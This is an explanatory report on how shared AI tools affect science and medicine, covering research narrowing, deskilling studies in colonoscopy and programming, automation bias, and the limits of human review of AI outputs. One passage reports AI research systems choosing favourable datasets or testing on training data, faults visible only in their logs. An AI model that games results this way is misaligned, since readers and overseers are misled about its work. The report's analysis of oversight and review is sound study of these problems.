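Shared tools can affect which questions scientists ask as well as the answers they get. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

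The researchers then placed the papers on a mathematical map, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how much of the map equal-sized samples covered. AI-assisted research covered 4.63% less than other research, and scientists' engagement with one another's work was 22% lower. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers toward subjects that already have plenty of data. A young biologist whose career depends on publications may do well to choose such a subject, even if the field would gain more from a neglected one.

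Ambitious and well-funded scientists may have been the first to adopt AI, so the tools probably did not cause the whole difference in output. The narrowing is harder to explain that way, but it is also much smaller than the difference in output. Most of the papers predate today's language models, so the study cannot establish what happens when most scientists use the same few assistants.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett expect those assistants to make science narrower still. In the Scientific American interview *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, they describe two kinds of monoculture. In a "monoculture of knowing", researchers favour the questions that AI tools can answer, because those questions lead to more papers. In a "monoculture of the knower", AI tools replace people who would have approached a problem from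 different directions, so false assumptions are more likely to survive. Scientists may also mistake the questions that suit AI for all the questions worth asking, and so not notice that their field has narrowed. Hao and colleagues' results fit the worry about a monoculture of knowing. The worry about a monoculture of the knower still rests mainly on argument, and AI tools could also introduce scientists to ideas from fields they would otherwise never have read about.

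Laboratories can share plain errors too. Mo cites a 2025 analysis of AlphaFold 3's predictions for 74 structures of a family of receptors that many drugs target. The predictions got the overall shape of the receptors right but often misplaced the molecule that binds to them. Drug researchers who rely on these predictions could all start from similar mistakes. Experiments can still reveal the mistakes, but there are far more predictions than anyone has time to test.

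### Shared errors among doctors, and shared corrections

A fair comparison between doctors and a shared model has to recognise that doctors also share errors, because they learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. In the 1980s, American doctors widely prescribed drugs such as flecainide to heart-attack survivors with irregular heartbeats, because the drugs suppressed the irregular beats. A randomised trial then found that the drugs more than doubled the death rate. Like the developers of the cost algorithm, the doctors had relied on something easy to measure that was a poor guide to what mattered.

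Doctors' errors also overlap on individual cases. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, most of the mid-career doctors and most of the senior ones got the same 17 of 40 cases wrong when they worked without AI. A language model got 13 of those 17 right. For patients with those diseases, a shared model could have been better than doctors who made the same errors.

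The earlier comparison assumed that doctors err independently. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, in the middle of the range cited for human forecasters, the standard deviation for 100 hospitals with a 3% error rate would be about 8 instead of 1.7. Replacing the doctors with one shared model would raise it to 14, which is less than double, rather than an eightfold increase. Nobody has measured this correlation for doctors at different hospitals, so the true increase could be larger or smaller.

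Doctors and models also share some errors. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with five models, all now several years old, on 2,133 written cases. Individual doctors failed to list the correct diagnosis 49% of the time overall and 62% to 70% of the time on cases that a model had missed, depending on the model. They still found the diagnosis in roughly a third of those cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) notes that the models' errors in this study differed more from the doctors' than from one another's. It also cites evidence from breast screening that lesions which are hard for radiologists are hard for AI too. On this evidence, a doctor's judgment is worth more than a second model's, provided the doctor judges the case independently.

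Another argument for shared tools is that their suppliers can correct them everywhere at once. A company can replace a model overnight, while persuading thousands of doctors to change a habit can take years. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) found that newer models correctly answered some kinds of medical question that older ones had got wrong. But as the Gemini comparison shows, a new version can also be worse, and it would reach customers just as quickly.

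The cost algorithm shows how far a correction can go once somebody finds the fault. Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which confirmed them on 3.7 million patients across the country. Together they tried a version that predicted patients' health as well as their costs, and it reduced the bias by 84%. They kept the same kind of model and changed only what it predicted. But hospitals had been using the algorithm without noticing the problem, and the researchers found it because they had unusual access to its inputs, its scores and the patients' later outcomes.

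## How people lose the skills to work without AI

A doctor's judgment is a useful check on a shared model only while the doctor can still make that judgment unaided. Experienced staff may lose this ability because AI does part of their work and they get out of practice. Trainees who have always had AI may never learn to work without it. And a hospital or laboratory may stop employing enough skilled people, even if those who remain are as good as ever.

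Each loss needs a different remedy. An expert who is out of practice may recover a skill within weeks, but a trainee who never learned it still has to be taught. If a department has shrunk from eight radiologists to five, practice won't make up for the missing staff.

### Experienced endoscopists in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured how well endoscopists found adenomas without AI, before and after they started using it. Four Polish centres installed a polyp-detection system in late 2021. It then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

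The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the installation with 648 from the three months after it, all done without AI. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, including age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower once the doctors had been using AI (odds ratio 0.69). Most of the endoscopists did worse than before, and only four did better.

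A six-point fall in the detection rate could matter to patients. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that each one-point rise in the rate goes with a 3% lower risk of bowel cancer after a colonoscopy. But the Polish endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas as before, 0.062 per colonoscopy at first and 0.063 later. These are the larger or more abnormal growths that are most likely to become cancer. They are rare, so the study could have missed quite a large change in how many were found.

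### What a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out

In a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of the AI. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the four centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues could not check whether the endoscopists were less careful, because they had no data on how long the endoscopists spent withdrawing the colonoscope, which is when they search for growths.

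Part of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate fell by 12 percentage points at the centre where it started highest, at 39.7%, and by much less at the two centres where it started lowest.

In the same three months, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% when they worked without it before it was introduced. After adjustment, this difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because they compared it with the unaided work of doctors whose skills had already been weakened by using it. But a change in patients or workload could have lowered detection rates both with and without AI, even if the doctors had lost no skill. Data from similar centres without AI would have helped to settle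 this. If their rates had fallen just as far, AI would probably not be the cause.

Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time for a doctor with decades of experience to forget how to search a bowel. Budzyń and colleagues think relying on AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms became worse at detecting cancer when they expected help from AI. A lapse of attention might reverse much faster than a loss of skill. The study drew several letters, including one with the same title by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). In reply, Budzyń and two of his co-authors described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

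### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which requires no laboratory analysis.

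| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the less experienced group's improvement while they had AI. Their apparent improvement after it was removed was mostly due to endoscopists with higher starting rates doing a larger share of the colonoscopies in the last phase. When the researchers adjusted for who did each colonoscopy, the difference almost disappeared (an odds ratio of 1.03). For the experienced group, the odds ratio was 0.93. Six of the 13 endoscopists ended up worse than they had started, five better and two about the same.

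The trial therefore does not support deskilling, but it can't rule it out. The confidence interval for the experienced group's odds ratio ran from 0.76 to 1.12, and the low end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The Polish interval, from 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps with this one, so both studies are compatible with a moderate decline.

The trial might have missed a decline for other reasons. The experienced Norwegians got no measurable benefit from the AI, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it. Doctors who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they were still learning. Their final colonoscopies came on average about two years after they joined the trial, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven did 25 or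 fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 mm. The Danish trial found a significant gain from AI only for adenomas of 1 to 5 mm, which suggests that a loss would also be most likely among small growths.

Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies mainly to timing. The Polish endoscopists worked unaided in between days with AI, while the Norwegians did so after they had stopped using it. A decline that fades once the AI is gone would explain both results. This is only partly reassuring for a hospital that loses its AI without warning, because most outages would end before the doctors had readjusted. The Norwegian trial combined all the colonoscopies in its last phase, so a dip in the first few days would hardly have shown in the results.

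Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after the centre introduced AI. The best endoscopists improved faster than before. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a "reassuring signal", but endoscopists may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

There is less evidence for radiology, pathology and general diagnosis. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four medical databases in July and August 2026 for studies of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. Of the nine main studies he assessed, only the Polish one measured how well doctors performed without AI after a period of using it. He chose the studies selectively and did not include the Norwegian trial, so he may have left out other such measurements.

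### Trainees who never learn the skill

Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, gastroenterologists in Israel, warned in another letter about the Polish study that AI could prevent trainees from learning to search properly. They cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less over the bowel wall when AI was on, which suggests that they were waiting for the software to mark something. Relying on the marks could be a serious problem with sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancer. The software is much less help in finding these, and a trainee who has only learned to look for its marks will miss the ones it doesn't mark.

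There is some evidence against this worry. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared endoscopists trained with AI to others trained conventionally. They concluded that AI had improved the quality of the trainees' later colonoscopies. But they studied only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

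Many scientists need to program for their research, and a randomised experiment has tested how using AI affects learning a new programming library. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who regularly wrote Python code and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. They then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they could find errors, read code and understand the ideas behind the library.

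The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That is about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The two groups' averages were 0.738 standard deviations apart (Cohen's *d*), so if the scores followed a bell curve, the average programmer without AI did better than about 77% of those who had it. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

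The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned. People also need to be able to find errors when they supervise AI, since somebody has to notice when its code is wrong.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group at work and found six ways of using the assistant:

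| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

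The people who asked the AI only about concepts learned far more than those who handed everything over to it, and took only two and a half minutes longer. But these groups were tiny, and people chose how they worked, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

The experiment measured what people had learned within about an hour, so it can't show whether AI leaves programmers less skilled after a year. Shen and Tamkin also told participants to work as fast as they could, which may have encouraged shortcuts. But they expect a greater loss with newer tools that write code without waiting for detailed questions, because even composing a question made some participants think about the task.

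Much less is known about research training. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that relying too much on AI could deskill scientists, especially junior ones, but they cite Shen and Tamkin and other researchers and did not measure the effect themselves. They also describe a theorist who used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write up a mathematical result and had to correct a false assumption in one step and point out relevant earlier work that the draft had left out. Emami and colleagues write that without the theorist's expertise, the same process would probably have failed or produced a misleading paper. A doctoral student who has always had AI write the proofs might not have noticed the false assumption.

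*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that experiments have repeatedly found AI can improve people's immediate work while their later unaided ability stays the same or falls. The result depends heavily on how people use it. The paper concludes that these findings justify tracking students over several years, but do not prove that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

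### A department staffed for the faster pace

A hospital can lose the ability to work without AI even if nobody's skill has declined. Take a radiologist who needs 75 seconds to report a simple X-ray without AI and about 45 with it. In six hours, she can report 288 X-rays without AI and 480 with it.

A department with 2,400 of these X-rays a day needs 50 hours of radiologists' time without AI and 30 hours with it. At six hours each, that is between eight and nine radiologists without AI, or five with it. Suppose the department doesn't replace those who leave, and is down to five when the AI fails. The share of the work it can still do is

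time available ÷ time needed = 30 ÷ 50 = 60%

The other 960 X-rays join a backlog every day. The department would need two thirds more radiologist time to keep up. If the radiologists had also got out of practice and took 90 seconds per report, they could do only half the work.

The department can be safe without keeping all its old posts. With seven radiologists instead of five, it could do 84% of the work without AI. Even with five, it could report every urgent X-ray as long as no more than 60% of all X-rays were urgent. The department should work this out before cutting the posts.

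The saving in this example is close to what researchers have measured in breast screening. According to Sánchez, a Swedish trial called MASAI, with almost 106,000 participants, compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. AI reduced the reading workload by 44%, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common than with standard reading. These are good reasons to adopt the system, but a screening programme that then cut its radiologists' hours by 44% would have only 56% of the time it needed to go back to two readers. It might just manage with one radiologist per mammogram, but would lose the second opinion. The trial measured workload rather than jobs, so we can't tell from it whether hospitals are making such cuts.

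### Skills that people can afford to lose

Van de Sande and colleagues argue in a letter that a decline in unaided performance is not always harmful. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest. Van de Sande and colleagues call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to what happened with calculators and autopilot. For example, an endoscopist who no longer has to study every frame for small growths might take more care to see the whole bowel wall and decide what to do about the growths already found. They consider this shift unsafe only if institutions fail to keep the abilities they need when the AI is absent or misleading.

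This is a reasonable argument, and doctors have given up many manual skills without regret. But if the Polish endoscopists had redirected their attention usefully, something else should have improved. They found no more advanced adenomas than before, and their overall detection rate was no higher even when they used AI. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure how much of the bowel wall the doctors saw or how well they treated what they found, so either may have improved.

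Whether a skill is safe to lose depends largely on what would happen if the AI were wrong or unavailable. A radiologist can safely lose the ability to word routine reports quickly, because a doctor can still learn what the scan shows from a clumsy report. But she still needs to recognize a bleed in the brain, because the AI may miss it and the patient may need treatment within the hour. Shen and Tamkin made a similar distinction in their quiz, which tested whether programmers could understand code and find what was wrong with it. They left out writing code from memory because people can easily look up the syntax.

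A fallback therefore needs people who can do the urgent work unaided and decide what can wait. Not everyone needs to be able to do this at full speed, as long as every shift has enough people who can. More people need to be able to notice errors, because everyone who approves the AI's work relies on that ability. In the imagined enzyme laboratory, one experienced enzymologist who can choose candidates by hand may be enough to keep the experiments going, but every scientist who uses the model's choices should be able to recognise an absurd one.

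### Keeping skills and checking them

The most common suggestion for preserving skills is to schedule regular work without AI. In letters, Van de Sande and colleagues propose periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and Levartovsky and Kopylov propose similar sessions for trainees. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that this would work. Its endoscopists did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was installed, probably far more than a hospital would schedule, and their unaided detection still fell. Either regular practice did not protect them, or something other than lack of practice caused the fall.

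Unaided sessions with real patients also put those patients at risk. If AI helps endoscopists find an adenoma in one more patient in eight, as it did in Denmark, a clinic that switched it off one day in ten would miss an adenoma in about one more patient in 80 overall. Simulation avoids this risk, but people may search more carefully when they know it's an exercise.

Training people before they get AI is another plausible remedy. Every endoscopist in the Norwegian trial had done at least 100 colonoscopies before joining, and the less experienced group showed no measurable loss afterwards. This fits the idea that early training helps, but the trial had no group without it for comparison. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that earlier experience offers limited protection when people learn something new. Even among programmers with seven or more years' experience, those with AI scored lower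 on average than those without it. Hospitals and laboratories might therefore have to provide some training without AI for each new technique, as well as at the start of a career.

Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately. Otherwise, a good combined result can hide a decline in unaided skill. This works better for a large group than for one doctor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate of *p* to a rate of *q* at the usual level of statistical significance, a hospital needs about

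7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

cases in each period. For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, that is about 820 unaided colonoscopies before and another 820 after. The Polish endoscopists did an average of 34 each in the second period. An individual check would have to use something more efficient, such as recorded colonoscopies in which experts have already marked every growth. Each recording can contain something to find, and every doctor can see the same ones, so differences between patients matter much less.

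Tests of how well people work without AI also need supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and a stricter warning in the second pilot only reduced this to about 25%. The researchers then used screen recordings to make sure nobody cheated. If a hospital lets its staff take an online test at home, the scores may mainly reflect the AI's ability.

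Another approach is to change the tool instead of taking it away. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that metacognitive feedback, which gets people to think about their own thinking, made them hand over less of their work to AI assistants. This is encouraging because the people who stayed mentally involved in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned the most. But a hospital would still need to test its staff without the assistant to find out whether they had kept the skill.

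## Why human review misses errors and what makes it work

A doctor who could spot an error unaided may still miss it when the AI's answer is already on the screen. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead people to reject it. It matters because human oversight (the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system, reject its outputs or stop it) often consists of one busy person approving one output at a time.

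### One draft on its way to a patient

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, messages her clinic to ask what she can take for a sore knee. An AI drafts a friendly, well-organised reply recommending ibuprofen, which can cause dangerous bleeding in people on warfarin. Her doctor has about a minute to review the draft, with thirty more messages waiting. Nothing in it looks wrong, because her medication list is on another screen. He can send the draft with one click, but to reject it he has to open her record, find the problem and write a new reply.

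Most doctors missed the errors when researchers tested this kind of review. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI drafts. Four drafts contained errors, and on average the doctors missed two thirds of them. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy. The messages were simulated, so the doctors may have taken less care than they would with real patients.

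Staff often reject AI drafts in ordinary work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the activity logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. But a discarded draft does not always mean that staff caught an error, since a doctor may dislike the tone or have no need to reply. The software drafted an answer to every message, including the 80% that never got a reply, which gave staff more to review.

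Doctors may also spend more time editing AI drafts than they would spend writing the replies themselves, according to a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors reported in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). A doctor with no time to edit will either ignore the draft or send it unchanged.

Overruling the AI is even harder when it warns of a serious disease. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst, while the software flags it as probably cancer. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the software was right. She therefore takes less personal risk by accepting the warning, even when the patient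 would be better off without the biopsy.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this behaviour to people's limited time and attention. When a proper check would take more of either than they can spare, they tend to accept the output without one. A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, similarly reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

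### Experiments with wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI answers critically. Half of them, chosen at random, got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If that difference came entirely from the three cases with errors, their scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

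The trial had no group without AI, so its result combines two effects. Doctors given wrong advice lacked the correct help that the others had, and some may also have shown automation bias, reaching a worse answer than they would have alone.

In a Spanish study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced diagnoses during every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only about half, chosen at random. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if not.

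Doctors therefore often made the same mistake as the AI without its influence, which fits the earlier evidence that some cases are hard for both doctors and models. The AI's influence can account for at most the other 17 points, and that difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). Even if the assistant sometimes misled doctors, it raised the share of consultations in which they listed the right diagnosis among up to three from 62.3% to 74.6%. However, the cases were deliberately difficult, the doctors could not look anything up, and the company that makes the assistant took part in the study.

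Experience partly protects reviewers from following wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

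*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared radiologists at different stages of training. Misleading AI nearly halved beginners' diagnostic accuracy on cancers, but had no such effect on advanced trainees who had completed a placement in breast imaging. Even when the AI was right, beginners put only 44% of cancers in the correct category on the standard scale of suspicion, so they had no reliable judgment of their own to compare with the AI's. A hospital that leaves checking the AI to its most junior staff is therefore relying on the people least able to catch its errors.

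### Rare errors and the arithmetic of review

In these experiments, between about a fifth and a half of the advice was wrong. Errors are usually much rarer in practice, and people are worse at finding rare things. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) measured this in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, a study of breast screening without AI. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read just those 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, they missed 12%. A doctor who has just approved 200 good AI drafts is probably more likely to miss an error for the same reason.

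Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 2% of them wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors. An improved model gets 0.5% wrong, but the reviewers have come to trust it and catch only a fifth of its errors.

| | Earlier model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 5 |
| Errors caught | 10 | 1 |
| Errors that reach patients | 10 | 4 |
| Review time per error caught, at two minutes per output | 3.3 hours | 33 hours |

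Patients are safer with the improved model, because four errors reach them instead of ten. The model accounts for the whole gain, since only five errors would reach patients even without review. The reviewers now catch one error in 1,000 reviews, so a manager could reasonably ask whether 33 hours of doctors' time might do more good elsewhere.

But the hospital has become worse at noticing errors, and noticing them is part of effective control. Suppose an update makes the model wrong in 50 of every 1,000 cases. Reviewers who still caught half of the errors would miss 25, while reviewers who catch a fifth would miss 40. The lower catch rate, which did little harm while the model was good, would now let through 15 more errors in every 1,000 cases.

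The hospital can't judge its reviewers by the number of errors they catch, either. One caught error in 1,000 outputs could mean that the reviewers caught the only error or that they missed four others. To find out which, somebody has to independently check a sample of the outputs or test the reviewers on outputs with known errors.

The table alone doesn't show that the hospital has lost control. A separate team might check a random sample every week, notice the effect of the bad update and switch back to the old version. The hospital would then keep effective control of the model even though individual reviewers catch very little. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this "systemic" oversight, which looks for patterns across many cases, from real-time oversight of single outputs. The algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs needed systemic oversight,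 because a doctor looking at one patient's score had little chance of noticing the bias.

### The argument that review is largely symbolic

Requiring a person to approve AI outputs is often called keeping a "human in the loop". In *The Lancet* on 6 June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argued that this kind of oversight works more as "symbolic reassurance than substantive protection", according to the summary posted by Pakenham-Walsh (2026) in *Who's really in the loop?*.

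Abulibdeh and colleagues give three reasons why human review can fall short. AI can spread existing inequities on a scale that no single clinician could. A lone reviewer, whom the rules treat as neutral, may not notice harms to people with several overlapping disadvantages, such as poor migrant women. And clinicians work under pressures that keep them from seriously questioning the AI. They add that in poorer countries, where clinicians may have very many patients, a rule that assumes a reviewer is always available could even increase the risk.

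They want AI to be one input among several in clinical discussions, community-run bodies to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and legal liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The article has no known published reply, but other critics have reached similar conclusions. The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II argues that oversight of medical AI relies too heavily on individual clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Toro-Tobon objects that this approach shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

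Of the three reasons, the experiments best support the one about clinicians' working conditions. The other two concern patterns across many patients, which even a reviewer with unlimited time might miss when looking at one case. Calling individual review "symbolic" is still somewhat too strong, because the doctors in the patient-message experiment caught a third of the faulty drafts. That is far too few for a safeguard, but it would have spared some patients bad advice.

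Another objection is that reviewers can make good AI worse. Medical Economics cites studies which found that where AI alone outperformed people, adding a person to check its work significantly lowered performance. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors working with AI did no better than AI alone. One reason may be that doctors often reject correct suggestions in favour of their first impressions, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues.

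In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Their first answer differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right 95.9% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right only 31.7% of the time. The cases where they rejected it may have been harder, but these clinicians do not seem to have trusted the AI too much.

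Unnecessary corrections matter more as models improve. In the example above, the improved model gets 995 of 1,000 outputs right. If reviewers wrongly change 1% of those, they introduce about ten errors while catching one. With the earlier model, they would have introduced about ten and caught ten. A hospital therefore needs to count the errors its reviewers introduce as well as those they catch.

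These studies are a weaker argument for removing doctors altogether. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) acknowledges that AI has outperformed doctors on isolated reasoning tasks, which don't reflect the full range of clinical work. Someone also has to notice when a model stops outperforming its reviewers.

### When science produces more than people can check

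Scientific review also has a problem of volume. On 12 February 2026, an AI system called FARS began generating ideas, running experiments and writing up the results. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) reports that it ran for more than 417 hours and wrote over 166 papers, or about one every two and a half hours. If each paper needed three human referees for five hours each, reviewing 166 papers would take 2,490 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person.

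An automated reviewer put about three quarters of the first 103 papers in its "acceptable" range. Pal and Mueller warn that automated reviewers may make the same errors as the systems they review. They built a tool that maps the papers and their recurring weaknesses, such as poor comparisons with earlier methods, so scientists can decide which papers to read closely. The tool does not check whether the papers' claims are true.

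Peer review was under strain before AI agents began producing research. Mo notes that major machine learning conferences receive tens of thousands of submissions and that the number of qualified reviewers can't keep up. She estimates that the gap between what AI agents can produce and what people can verify could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. She assumes that the length of the tasks agents can complete will keep doubling every four to seven months, while the amount people can check stays constant. The estimate deserves little weight, because longer tasks do not translate directly into more papers, and AI can do some of the checking.

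Her point about what reviewers can see is stronger. She cites an evaluation of two AI research systems by Luo and colleagues, which found faults such as choosing favourable datasets or testing a model on its training data. Luo and colleagues needed the systems' logs and code to detect these faults, which people who read only the finished paper could easily miss. A referee who gets only the paper has the same problem as the doctor who sees only the draft reply.

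Mathematics has a better way to cope with volume, because computers can check proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many, but not all, came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

To verify a theorem formally in Lean, a person or an AI has to write the statement and its proof in exact code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. If the proof passes, mathematicians don't need to check each step. Human reviewers can tire or come to trust an author, but the kernel applies the same checks to the 722nd proof as to the first.

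The kernel cannot check whether the coded statement means what the manuscript claims. For example, in Lean's natural numbers, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0, and so does dividing by zero. An author who overlooks these conventions may write a statement that is easier to prove than the intended theorem, or different from it. An expert still has to read the statement and definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof. The kernel also cannot check whether a result is new or important, or whether the mathematics describes the world. A proof about a model of blood flow can be valid even if the model is inaccurate.

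Manuscripts without a formal proof still need human readers. If each took an expert a week, a hundred would take one expert about two years. Claims in biology and medicine are even harder to check, because most depend on experiments that a proof checker cannot repeat.

### Judging first and planting errors

Reviewers are less likely to defer to the AI if they record their own answer before seeing the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they were more independent but no better at telling when it was right. Answering first didn't lengthen the task in this study, but it would with a tool that drafts replies, because the doctor would have to write a reply before seeing the draft. The method is better suited to questions with short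 answers, such as whether a scan shows a bleed.

Planted errors would let a hospital measure its reviewers' catch rate. If it plants 100 errors and reviewers catch 20, their true catch rate for such errors is probably between 13% and 29%. An independent expert would have to check about 20,000 outputs to find 100 natural errors from a model that is wrong 0.5% of the time. Planted errors should also keep reviewers more alert by making errors less rare, though this is inferred from the mammogram study and has not been tested in AI review. The software would have to stop every planted error from reaching a patient, even if the reviewer had approved it. The measured catch rate would apply only to the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

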